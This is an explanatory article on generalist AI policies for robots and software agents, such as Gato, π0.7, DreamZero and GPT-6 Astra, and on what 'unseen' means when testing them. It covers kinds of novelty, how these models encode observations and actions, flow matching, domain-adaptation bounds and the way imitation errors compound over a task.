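# Generalist AI policies and whether they work on data they were not trained on

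## What a generalist policy is and what counts as unseen

A generalist policy is a single trained model that chooses actions in many different tasks, such as playing video games, operating software or controlling robots. The word "policy" comes from control theory and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where it means a rule for choosing an agent's next action from what it observes. Engineers used to build a separate policy for each job, such as playing one Atari game or picking one kind of part out of a bin. More recently, developers have trained large neural networks on data from many jobs, using the same network with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for all of them. An early example was DeepMind's Gato (2022), which played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Current generalist policies include vision-language-action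 models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and general-purpose language models that act through a browser or other tools.

A deployed generalist policy will eventually face conditions its training data did not cover, such as a kitchen with an odd sink, a website that changed last week, or a robot with a longer arm. It is hard to tell from the literature how well policies work in such conditions, partly because researchers use "unseen" for tests of very different difficulty. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call the measurement of generalization "the Wild West of modern robotics".

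### A robot arm that clears a table

A robot arm might be used to clear a table after a meal. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a version of this job called bussing, in which rubbish goes into a trash bin and dishes go into a tub. An observation is what the network receives at one moment. For π0.7, this is images from up to four cameras and the current positions of the robot's joints. An action is a command to the motors, given either joint by joint or as a target for the gripper. A data source is whatever supplies the inputs, which here is the cameras and joint sensors. For a software agent, it might be a web page.

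Gao and colleagues define a task as a range of starting situations, an instruction in words, and a test of success that returns 1 or 0. A domain is a family of tasks that share observations, actions and rules. All the tabletop tasks for this one arm make up a domain, and chess makes up another.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, puts the pieces together in one line:

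a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g)

Here π is the policy, g is the task, and h_t is the history, meaning every observation and action up to time t. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and the arm carries out one action sampled according to those probabilities. The history matters because a single image of the table does not show the fork that fell behind the bin ten seconds ago. Including g allows one policy to perform many tasks.

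Zhu then defines the aim of a generalist agent as the highest expected total reward, averaged over environments and tasks. If that average covers only the environments and tasks in the training data, a high score shows that one network has learned many jobs, which is useful and used to be difficult, but not that it can do a job missing from the data. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) criticise much of their field for testing policies in exactly the environment used for training, and say that the resulting policies did badly on even slightly altered levels. A generalist policy could in principle have the same fault on every task it was trained on.

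### What can be new

Gao and colleagues sort novelty by what it does to the policy's inputs and outputs. Start from a base task. A change is visual if it alters the images the policy receives at the start, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would now have to move differently. A change can be several of these at once, which gives seven combinations, and the authors divide these further into 22 axes. For the table-clearing arm the main cases look like this:

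| What is new | At the table | Does the right movement change? |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Another tablecloth, dimmer light, more clutter | Only if the clutter is in the way |
| Object | A teapot where there were only cups | Usually |
| Instruction | "Take away anything people drink from" | No, only the wording |
| Task | Lay the table | Yes |
| Embodiment (the robot's body) | A longer arm or another gripper | Yes |
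| Sensor or data format | A camera moved to the far side, or depth images in place of colour | No, though every image changes |
| Rules of the environment | Wet plates slip, or glass now goes in its own crate | Yes |

The arm may not be able to see the changes in the last row. A plate that is heavier than it looks changes neither the image nor the instruction, so the arm can only find out by lifting it. New sorting rules change the goal, and Kirk and colleagues note that when the goal varies, the policy often needs some indication of it, because otherwise no single policy could succeed in every case. An arm that puts glass in the old tub because nobody told it about the crate has therefore not failed to generalise.

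Researchers have tested some of these kinds of novelty more than others. Of the 55 test environments in the 2021 survey, 42 varied the starting situation, 29 varied appearance, and 19 varied the dynamics (how the world responds to actions). Only one varied the dynamics alone. Researchers vary appearance more often than dynamics because recolouring a simulated scene takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

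Even within one row of the table, data can be new to different degrees. *Benchmarking Interaction-Oriented Aerial Mobility across Heterogeneous Environments* (2026), a benchmark for flying robots, separates new flights through scenes that were in the training set from flights through scenes that were not. The network never trained on the trajectories in either group. For the arm, the first group is like a new mess on a familiar table, and the second is like a table in somebody else's house.

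### How much help the policy gets

In zero-shot use, the arm starts work in the new kitchen with no training examples or demonstrations from that kitchen. With in-context adaptation, the weights stay fixed, but the network uses the input it receives while working. For example, if a plate slips and the network's input includes the slip, it may grip the next plate harder. With fine-tuning, engineers collect a small set of data in the new kitchen and train the weights further on it.

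Zero-shot use and in-context adaptation can overlap. Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot use as having no extra training in the test environment and no data from it beforehand, but they allow a policy to adjust within a single episode. A robot arm that tightens its grip halfway through a task therefore still counts as zero-shot.

Physical Intelligence's web post *π0.7* (2026) shows how much a robot's results can depend on help. Given a one-line instruction to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. With the same weights, it did much better when a person talked it through the steps, though the person was then supplying the plan. The engineers then used those spoken steps, without recording any new movements, to fine-tune a high-level policy that issues the steps itself, so the robot could work without a coach. The coached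 and uncoached results could both fairly be described as the robot using an air fryer nobody trained it on, but they are rather different achievements.

### A grid of tasks and robots

Suppose a company has the following training data:

| | Clear table | Fold shirts | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-armed robot | data | data | data |
| Large industrial arm | none | data | data |
| Robot bought last week | none | none | none |

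A company could describe two different tests as "unseen" in a press release. Asking the industrial arm to clear the table tests the policy on a robot and a task that appear in the training data separately but never together, while asking the robot bought last week to do it tests the policy on a robot that isn't in the data at all.

Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, built a policy in which the difference is plain to see. They split the network into one module per task and one per robot. For robot r doing task k, the output is

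f_r( g_k(task observation), robot observation )

The task module g_k receives information such as object positions and passes a summary to the robot module f_r, which turns it into motor commands. The gap in the industrial arm's row can be filled by connecting the table-clearing module, trained on the small robot, to the industrial arm's module, trained on shirts and drawers. This requires both modules to be trained already, and the robot bought last week has no trained f_r. Devin and colleagues therefore require both the robot and the task to appear in the training cases, though not necessarily together.

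A trained robot module and a trained task module may not work together. With only three robots and three tasks, the modules overfitted. A robot module could in effect learn a separate interface for each task it met in training, and a new task module would then fit none of them. Narrowing the channel between modules and randomly switching off units during training (dropout) countered this by making the modules use a common format.

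Today's generalist policies are mostly single networks without such separable parts, but they still lack information about a new robot. Their training data doesn't record how that robot's joints respond to a command, so the policy has to infer this from a description of the robot, its similarity to other robots, or the effects of its own first movements.

The best-known recent result belongs in the industrial arm's row. π0.7 folded shirts on a pair of large UR5e industrial arms about as often as expert human operators who had also never folded shirts with those arms. The company had no folding data from the arms, but it did have data from them on other tasks. The result is therefore evidence about recombining familiar tasks and robots, and doesn't show whether a policy works on a robot it has no data from, such as the one bought last week.

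### Interpolation, recombination and extrapolation

The same distinction applies to quantities. Kirk and colleagues imagine a policy trained in simulated worlds that differ in friction and gravity. In each world, one of the two is set between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. In the table example, this is like an arm that has handled slippery plates and light plates, but never a plate that was both.

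A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation, since it lies within what training covered. Friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 is recombination, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation, because each value occurred in training but never the two together. Friction 0.2 is extrapolation, because friction was never that low in training. The survey also describes recombination geometrically, as the region inside the convex hull of the training set, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains it. That doesn't quite match the example, because the point (0.5, 0.5) falls outside the hull. It is safer to define recombination as a case where each part appeared in training but the combination did not.

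The survey ranks interpolation along a measurable quantity as probably the easiest case, followed in order of difficulty by new combinations of categories, extrapolation along a quantity, and an entirely new category. According to the survey, there is "no reason to expect" correct behaviour from standard reinforcement learning at entirely unseen values, though prior knowledge from related settings might change this. Large pretrained models are meant to supply such knowledge.

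Robot bodies are hard to place on such a scale because there is no midpoint between a gripper and a suction cup. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by describing each link of a simulated robot with 48 numbers covering its shape, joint and position. The interpolation test uses an arm with the same structure as the training arms but different proportions. The composition test joins familiar parts in a new way. One policy learns to push a block with a simple body that ends in a flat plate, and to reach for targets with a UR5 arm that ends in a stick. The policy then has to push with a UR5 arm that ends in a plate. The extrapolation test uses a body whose structure was absent from training.

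Policies trained on several bodies handled new proportions of a simple three-jointed arm well. On composition and extrapolation they did much worse than policies trained for one body, and their success rate was essentially 0% when they had to push a block with a real-world arm design whose structure was unfamiliar. Parakh and colleagues trained these networks from scratch in simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how a VLA with web-scale pretraining would do. But it shows that recombining familiar parts can be nearly as hard as extrapolation.

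### Why it is hard to prove that a test is unseen

All of this assumes that somebody knows what is in the training data. That is easy with small datasets but harder with one like π0.7's, which combines demonstrations on many robots, recordings of earlier models at work, open robot datasets, videos of people and material from the web. The robots' own recordings from the generalization tests were kept out of training, but the π0.7 paper still concedes that tasks cannot be classified with certainty as "seen" or "unseen". Related skills may appear elsewhere in the data under another label, or as an incidental part of another task.

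In the air fryer example, Physical Intelligence had to do "a lot of searching" to find two episodes in which a robot in a home closed an air fryer, along with some footage from DROID, a public robot dataset. Those episodes look quite different from loading a sweet potato.

The paper replies that the model may well be "remixing" skills from other situations, and that this is "the essence of compositional generalization". Whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of old parts, the user gets a robot that does the job without fresh data. That is a good answer for someone who only needs the job done, but it is less help to someone who has to predict the next failure. If success depends on the parts being somewhere in the data, predicting failure requires knowing which parts are there, and the paper has just explained why nobody quite knows that.

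Outsiders have a harder time telling what a model was trained on. Parakh and colleagues observe that large robot models have often shown "zero-shot" skill on robots that were in their pretraining data. *FlowEval* (2026), a study of how much adaptation robot models need on deployment, had to rely on model releases and company blogs to sort its test settings into seen and unseen. Text can at least be checked mechanically for matching strings, but no comparable check exists for a way of grasping a plate. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a study of small language models that choose among fixed options, counts a dataset as unseen only if the training material did not draw on that dataset or its parent corpus and under 0.5% of the test items match text found in training. Only 4 of the 22 datasets in one benchmark passed.

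One way to avoid testing a model on its own training data is to use material released after the model. *RoboTrustBench* (2026) grades models that generate video of robots at work, and its test cases come from the DROID dataset, which some of those models may have trained on. As a check, it also tested one model on 30 cases from a dataset released after that model, and no score changed by more than 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. *RoboGaze* (2026) goes further by using newly generated clips, though its instructions and opening images still come from public datasets. New recordings ensure that the model was not trained on those exact files, but it may still have trained on many similar scenes.

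A cleverer approach is to pick a task where copying the training data gives the wrong result. The π0.7 team asked its robot to do the bussing job backwards, putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish tub. The training data surely contain plenty of dishes and bins, but a policy that repeats the usual pattern will still fail.

Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) write in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* that calling a robot "unseen" "says little about the difficulty of generalization". They want studies to state how the robot differs from those in training, which control interface it uses, and what the study assumes about the task. Studies should also report what information about the robot's body and what interaction data the policy had at test time, and whether the test used a held-out pairing or a robot with no data.

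They also ask whether the old motion still works on the new robot. Sometimes the robot can move its gripper along the same path by bending its joints differently. In other cases it needs another strategy. For example, one robot may unfold a garment well by shaking it, while another can't shake it that way and has to unfold it slowly, step by step. For the table-clearing arm, a report might read: "The arm is 30 centimetres longer than any other arm in the training data and takes joint commands. The data include it folding shirts but never clearing tables. It had no demonstrations, and it had to carry plates one at a time because it cannot lift a stack."

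## How one network learns to act in many domains

A network controlling a robot arm takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motor commands, while one playing an Atari game takes in screen images and outputs button presses. To train one network to do both, developers have to put all these inputs and outputs into a common format. The format they choose also affects what information the network could have about a domain missing from its training data.

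### Gato's single stream of tokens

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a network with 1.2 billion weights trained on 604 tasks by treating control as a kind of language modelling. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a numbered piece of text. Gato does the same with a stream that mixes text, images, joint readings and button presses.

Pieces of text take the numbers 0 to 31,999, and button presses take 0 to 1,023. Images stay outside the numbering: the software cuts them into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turns each square into a vector. Continuous values such as joint angles take the numbers 32,000 to 33,023. Suppose the elbow of the table-clearing arm is at 0.30 radians, or about 17 degrees:

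1. The value already lies between −1 and 1, so it needs no rescaling. (A compressing formula first squeezes larger values into that range.)
2. Gato divides the range into 1,024 equal bins, each about 0.00195 wide. The value 0.30 is 1.30 above the bottom of the range, and 1.30 / 0.00195 is about 665.6, so it falls in bin 665, counting from zero.
3. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,665.

An output token goes through the same steps in reverse. The middle of bin 665 is about 0.2998, so the rounding error is at most a thousandth of a radian.

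Each moment of an episode becomes a run of observation tokens, a separator and then the action tokens. Training minimises this loss over a sequence:

loss = − Σ_l m_l · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

Here s_l is the token at position l, and p_θ is the probability that the network, with weights θ, assigns to that token given the earlier ones. The mask m_l is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learned which button an expert pressed after a given screen, but training never required it to predict the next screen.

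Token 32,665 could be an elbow angle in one domain and the speed of a joint in another, so the network has to work out the meaning from the token's position and its neighbours. Some tasks also have the same observations and actions, so the token stream may not show which task to do. Reed and colleagues therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task. In their control tests, they gave Gato the opening of a successful demonstration by default, so these results did not come from an instruction alone.

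Gato scored above half the expert level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, all of which were in its training data. In a new domain, it could draw on related control tasks, the demonstration in its prompt, or the web text and captioned images that made up about 15% of its training. Reed and colleagues expected that it would usually need some extra data as well. The training sequences were only 1,024 tokens long, so a single sequence could rarely include events far apart in time.

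### Starting from a model of images and text

Gato learned words, pictures and movements together from scratch. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually starts as a vision-language model already trained on a very large collection of images and text, and its developers then train it further on robot data. The network therefore doesn't need robot data to learn what a teapot, for example, looks like.

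*Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (Hong and Ren, 2026) explains step by step how OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, works. Two image encoders each describe the camera image as 256 patches, and a small network converts these into the kind of vectors a language model uses for words. The language model then predicts seven action tokens, and a decoder turns them into the seven numbers of a robot command. The decoder scales these numbers with values specific to a training dataset, so a robot that appears in no dataset needs a scale from another source. OpenVLA also receives only the current image and the instruction, so it has no record of objects that have gone out of view, such as a fork that fell behind a bin.

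Hong and Ren describe all such systems in two stages. With h_t for the history and g for the task, as before:

y_t ~ f_θ(· | h_t, g), then a_t ~ q_θ(· | y_t, h_t, g)

The model f produces an output y, which may be one action, a series of actions or a video. The second stage, q, turns y into the action the robot carries out. The policy consists of both f and q, so changing q can change the robot's behaviour even if f stays the same.

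### How π0.7 produces a movement

π0.7 has about 5 billion weights, divided between two connected networks. The larger one is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, initialised from Google's Gemma 3, and engineers call it the backbone. The smaller one is an "action expert" of 860 million parameters. When the arm clears a table, one cycle goes like this:

1. The backbone receives the camera images and joint positions, along with a prompt and up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart.
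2. The action expert reads the backbone's internal activations and produces an action chunk, which is a list of the next 50 commands.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. One pass through the network takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds, which is too long to compute each command separately. The network therefore produces commands in chunks, but the arm then follows a plan based on older images for a third or half of a second. If a plate starts to slip just after a chunk begins, the arm can't correct for it until a later chunk.

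Ai and colleagues state the training objective as:

max_θ E_D [ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

- θ is the set of weights that training adjusts, and π_θ is the policy with those weights.
- D is the training dataset, and E_D is the average over examples drawn from it.
- a_{t:t+H} is the action chunk, starting at time t and covering H steps.
- o_{t−T:t} is the recent observations, going back T steps.
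- C_t is the context, meaning the instruction and everything else in the prompt.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given what the robot had observed and been told. This supervised imitation of recorded behaviour is called behaviour cloning. The objective rewards matching the recordings, so whether the plate reached the tub matters only if the data or the context reflect it. The formula is slightly idealised, because the action expert's training method optimises an approximate lower bound on the quantity it gives.

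### Flow matching

That method, flow matching, turns random noise into an action chunk in several small steps. It helps when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose half the demonstrators carried a plate around the left side of a wine glass and half around the right. A network trained to minimize the squared error of a single guess would output the average path, which goes through the glass. Gato's tokens avoid this problem because each bin has its own probability, but Gato has to generate the numbers one after another.

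Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, write out the equations for a different robot model that also uses flow matching. Take a recorded action a_1 and some random noise a_0, and mix them:

a_τ = τ · a_1 + (1 − τ) · a_0

The mixture is pure noise at τ = 0 and the recorded action at τ = 1. The network receives the mixture, τ and the context. Training penalises the squared difference between the network's output and the velocity v = a_1 − a_0, which points from the noise a_0 to the recorded action a_1.

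For a single joint, suppose the noise is −0.5 and the recorded action is 0.3. Halfway along, the mixture is −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8. Moving from −0.1 at that velocity for the remaining half gives −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, which is the recorded action.

When π0.7 is in use, it has no recorded action to aim for. It starts with noise for all 50 commands, then takes five steps, each time predicting a velocity and moving the commands part of the way in that direction. Different starting noise can lead to a path left or right of the glass, so the model doesn't have to output an average of the two.

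The backbone learns by an older method, predicting a compressed, tokenised version of the same action chunk, much as Gato predicted its action tokens. Corrections computed for the action expert do not reach the backbone, because the π0.7 team found that token prediction gives a more stable training signal.

### Using the context to separate good data from bad

π0.7's training data include careful demonstrations, clumsy ones and outright failures. Suppose one operator lowered each plate into the tub and another dropped plates in from a height, both under the instruction "clear the table". Nothing in the input would tell the network which to imitate. Ai and colleagues say that naive training on such data gives a model that "averages together different modes". Flow matching prevents the crudest kind of averaging, but a policy that copied its data perfectly would still drop plates about as often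 as the operators did.

Their solution is to describe each episode in the context, including how well it went:

| Part of the context | Example for the table-clearing arm | Where it comes from in use |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask text | "Pick up the blue plate" | A high-level policy or a person |
| Subgoal images | The plate held over the tub, from each camera | A separate image-generating model |
| Speed | An episode of about 2,000 steps | A fairly fast value from recordings of the task |
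| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | True or false | Always false |
| Control mode | Commands for the joints or for the gripper's position | The engineers' choice |

The network can then learn that dropping plates goes with a quality score of 2 and lowering them goes with a 5. It still learns from both episodes where plates are and how the gripper closes. In use, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Without the speed, quality and mistake labels, performance fell on every task in that comparison.

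During training, the team randomly omitted parts of the context so that the model could work without them. This also allows classifier-free guidance, in which the software computes the movement with and without the quality labels and exaggerates the difference to push the robot further towards fast, careful behaviour.

These labels are less informative for a task with no recorded episodes. The speed setting, for example, comes from the 15th percentile of a task's episode lengths, which can't be calculated without recordings. The meaning of "quality 5" has to carry over from other tasks.

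Subgoal images are more promising here. At least every four seconds, a separate model with 14 billion parameters draws what the cameras should show once the subtask is done. The team built it by taking a web-trained image generator and training it further on robot data, videos of people and other web data. If no robot in the data has used a certain appliance, this model may still be able to draw the appliance with its door open. The action network then only has to find a movement that leads from the current image to the drawn one. The images were critical to success when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the opposite of the usual direction in the data.

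π0.7 therefore has several possible sources for what its own robot data lack: web pretraining in both models, other robots, videos of people, and a person who gives instructions step by step. None of them supplies a new sense, and π0.7 has no direct measurement of touch and no sound. All the robots in the paper also have two-fingered parallel grippers, so the robot data teach little about how to command a suction cup.

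### World action models

Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA think that VLAs start from the wrong kind of web data. A VLA can move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned who she is from captioned images and how to move objects from robot data. They say it will fail to untie a shoelace if the robot data contain no untying. Unlike still images, videos show how a lace comes loose.

Their model, DreamZero, is a world action model, which predicts future images together with actions. It starts from a 14-billion-parameter video generator and adds small components for joint readings and commands. The probability it learns can be split in two:

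p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

Both factors also depend on the current joint positions. The first factor predicts what the cameras will show next. The second, called inverse dynamics, predicts which commands would produce that video. The equation holds for any such probability, but it is useful here because the two factors can learn from different data. Video of a person untying a lace contains no motor commands, but it can still train the first factor. The second needs recordings from the robot itself. The policy might therefore learn a new task mostly from video, but to control a new robot it needs at least some data from that robot. DreamZero's developers used 30 minutes of data for their new robot.

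DreamZero uses a single network to remove noise from the video and the actions together, with the flow-matching method above. After the robot carries out a chunk, real camera images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so errors in the predicted video don't build up from chunk to chunk. A plain implementation took 5.7 seconds per chunk, which is far too slow for a robot. DreamZero cuts this to about 0.15 seconds, or roughly seven chunks a second.

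In most of DreamZero's failures, the arm did what the predicted video showed, but the video was wrong. This suggests that the plan comes from the video prediction, and Ye and colleagues infer that better video models would make better policies.

However, some evidence suggests that a model doesn't need to predict future frames at run time. Zhu discusses Fast-WAM, which trained on video and actions together but doesn't generate future frames when in use. It performed about as well as models that do. Video prediction may help largely during training. A robot command often has about seven numbers, while a camera image has hundreds of thousands, so predicting images gives the network much more to learn from in each example. If so, DreamZero's predicted video may be partly a by-product of what it learned.

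Video also doesn't record some physical properties, such as the weight of a closed carton. And as Zhu points out, the robot may be unable to produce a predicted change. A video generator trained on many videos of human hands could show a movement that a two-fingered gripper can't make.

### Frontier agents

A frontier agent is a general-purpose language model that acts by writing. In a browser, it receives the page's text or a screenshot and writes code or a command to click or type, which software then carries out. Zhu notes that training a language model on a stream of observations and actions, written as tokens, can teach it both to choose actions and to predict their results. Gato's format is similar, but a frontier agent starts with what it has learned from internet text about how events unfold. Zhu also notes that a model that predicts plausible events may still be wrong about the results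 of an unfamiliar action.

Researchers at first used language models to control robots only indirectly. SayCan chose among skills a robot had already learned, and Code as Policies wrote programs that called ready-made control functions. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the learned skills and let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose each movement of a simulated two-armed robot.

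At every turn, Astra receives three colour images, the robot's joint and gripper state, and a text record of the episode. It also has a written description of the task and how it is scored, but it gets no depth measurements, object positions or score. It must reply with one of two tool calls. One sets a target position, angle or opening for a gripper, and the other is for giving up. Ordinary planning software works out how the joints should reach the target, moves the arm and reports how far the arm ended up from the target.

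Astra fully completed 22.5% of 2,100 trials on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, more than any of the 40 public robot policies. The comparison isn't quite even, since those policies did not receive the written task descriptions. Astra's results also varied widely between tasks. It arranged digits into the largest number in 60% of trials, against 4.7% for the best robot policy, but it built a tower in only 2%, against 78.7%. This fits the idea that its knowledge comes largely from text and images, which are more useful for learning what a large number is than for learning how to place a block without knocking over the others.

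An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, completed under 1% of trials through the same interface. Something in Astra's training made a large difference, but we can't tell what from this experiment. Zhang and colleagues did no robot-specific fine-tuning for their evaluation, but we can't infer from this how much robot data OpenAI had already used.

The software around the model, called the harness, also affects performance greatly. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept Astra's weights fixed and changed its harness one part at a time, scoring each version on 111 RoboDojo episodes. The original harness scored 29.7 out of 100. Keeping every image from the episode and stopping each movement after about 0.8 seconds to take a new image raised the score to 38.0. Adding clearer readings from the robot's grippers and depth estimates computed from the ordinary colour images raised it to 42.4. The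 score reached 50.3 when the model could also run code to calculate positions in space and make any number of decisions.

Depth images also cut the number of times a gripper closed on nothing, from 41 to 16 over 42 episodes. Some failures that looked like a lack of skill were therefore due to missing input. In Hong and Ren's terms, the model f was the same throughout, and the gains came from changes to its inputs and to how q carried out its commands.

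This makes the prompt and the harness unusually useful in a domain the training data didn't cover. An engineer can describe a new robot in words or connect a new sensor without retraining anything, and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) includes tests of whether Astra can use touch. But the model's only information about the current scene is what the harness sends it, as a series of snapshots.

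The gaps between snapshots can be long. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) had Astra control a walking robot for 30 simulated seconds. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total, and the simulator's physics had to pause during every call. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra tried to pick a moving object off a conveyor belt and missed.

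## What theory says about acting where there was no data

Web pretraining, a written prompt or a person's coaching can give a policy information about a domain that its action data don't cover. Sometimes none of these sources determines which action is right, and in those cases a better architecture can't help.

Suppose a robot trains in a room with a green lamp and two levers. The left lever always releases a ball, and the right lever never does. Engineers then replace the green lamp with a red one. The lamp's colour might make no difference, or red light might reverse the levers so that only the right one releases a ball. Both possibilities fit the training data, because they differ only under red light, which the robot never encountered in training.

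Suppose the two worlds are equally likely and the robot gets ten pulls. A policy that always pulls the same lever under a red lamp gets ten balls in one world and none in the other, so it averages five. Choosing at random on each pull also averages five. Neither more practice under the green lamp nor a network a hundred times larger would change these averages. But a policy that can see whether its first pull worked, and switch levers if it didn't, averages ½ + 9 = 9.5 balls, since only the first pull can fail.

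Prior knowledge helps too. If experience with other machines makes it 90% likely that the colour is irrelevant, always pulling left averages nine balls, and adjusting after the first result raises this to 9.9. Web pretraining could help a policy in a new domain in the same way, provided that domain resembles the rest of the world in the relevant respect.

### A bound on error in a new domain

The best-known general result concerns classifiers, which make one decision per input. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) consider a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes, such as "trash" and "dish" for the things on a table. Their definition of a domain is narrower than a robot engineer's: a probability distribution over inputs, plus a rule that gives the correct label for each input. The labelled training data come from a source domain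 S, and the classifier then has to work in a target domain T. They prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the target error, meaning the share of target inputs that h gets wrong.
- ε_S(h) is the source error, the same share in the source domain.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the domains. Take any two classifiers that the learning method could have produced, and measure how often they disagree with each other in each domain. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any such pair.
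- λ is the error of the best joint hypothesis. It is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier available to the method can achieve.

Suppose the table-clearing arm mislabels 2% of objects in home kitchens and has to move to a canteen. The pair of classifiers with the largest gap disagree on 3% of the home objects and 18% of the canteen's, so half the divergence is 0.15. If λ is 0.03, the arm will mislabel at most 20% of the canteen's objects. (When engineers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

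The proof is short. Let h* be the best joint classifier. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often in the target than in the source, and in the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) + ½ d(S, T)

and the two errors of h* together make λ.

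Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels from the target domain. They collect unlabelled images from both domains and train another classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more accurately it does this, the larger the divergence. They can't estimate λ this way, because it depends on the target's correct labels. For example, photographs of a canteen's tables can show that there are paper cups on them, but not whether the canteen throws the cups away or collects them in the tub.

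For a large neural network, the bound is often too loose to be useful. Such a network can probably distinguish almost any two kitchens, which puts half the divergence close to 1, so the bound allows an error of about 100% even if the policy works well in the new kitchen. The formula is more useful as a list of what can go wrong: the policy may be poor even in conditions like those it was trained in, the new inputs may look different, or the right answers may have changed.

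### Whether a cleverer method could avoid the problem

The bound applies to a classifier chosen without regard to the target domain. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can do better in general by also using unlabelled target data. This holds even with any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and even under covariate shift, the assumption that any given input has the same correct label in both domains.

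Their construction puts evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, form the source domain, and the even-numbered points form the target domain. With enough points, any stretch of the line holds almost the same share of each set, so the divergence is tiny for classifiers that split the line at a threshold. But the even-numbered points might all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1, and the learner has no evidence either way. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both domains.

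Whatever classifier the learner produces, its error rates in the two possible targets add up to 1, so its error is at least ½ in at least one of them. This is the lever problem with a whole domain in place of one lamp. A small divergence alone therefore doesn't guarantee success, and a second construction shows that a small λ alone doesn't either. The two together are enough, and assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition.

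A common fix is to give extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the target data. Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors describe two problems that look identical to the learner. Re-weighting cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one problem and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

Another repair is to train a network so that its internal features look the same in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, in which the features match and the source error is small, but the classifier still fails in the target domain. In the lever example, a network that discards colour can't distinguish the red room from the green one. It makes no errors under the green lamp, but in one of the two worlds it pulls the wrong lever every time in the red room. *A survey on domain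 adaptation theory* (2020) points out that reducing the divergence between domains can be insufficient if no classifier has a low error in both.

Unlabelled data from the new domain are still useful. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under much stronger assumptions about how the domains are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some of their settings, though, nearly all of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the new domain, which are usually easy to collect.

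These are all worst-case results. They rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible target, but they don't show how often such cases occur in real kitchens. Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors accept that people, animals and machines do adapt in practice. Anyone who promises a particular error rate in a domain the model wasn't trained on is relying on an assumption about how that domain resembles the training domain. This is also true of conformal prediction, a method that attaches error rates to a model's outputs, because its basic guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate it.

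### How mistakes build up over a task

A policy's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. If a robot arm knocks over a cup, the next image shows a cup on its side, and the people who recorded the demonstrations may never have knocked one over. The arm is then more likely to make another mistake, which can take it further from anything in its training data.

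Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that because of this effect the regret bound for imitation grows with the square of the task's length. (Regret is the shortfall compared with an ideal or expert policy.) A simple version of the argument goes like this. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still in situations the expert would have reached, and suppose the worst, that after one mistake every later step goes wrong. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step 1 spoils T steps, a first mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

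ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

With one mistake per thousand steps, this gives about 5 bad steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. If mistakes had no after-effects, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

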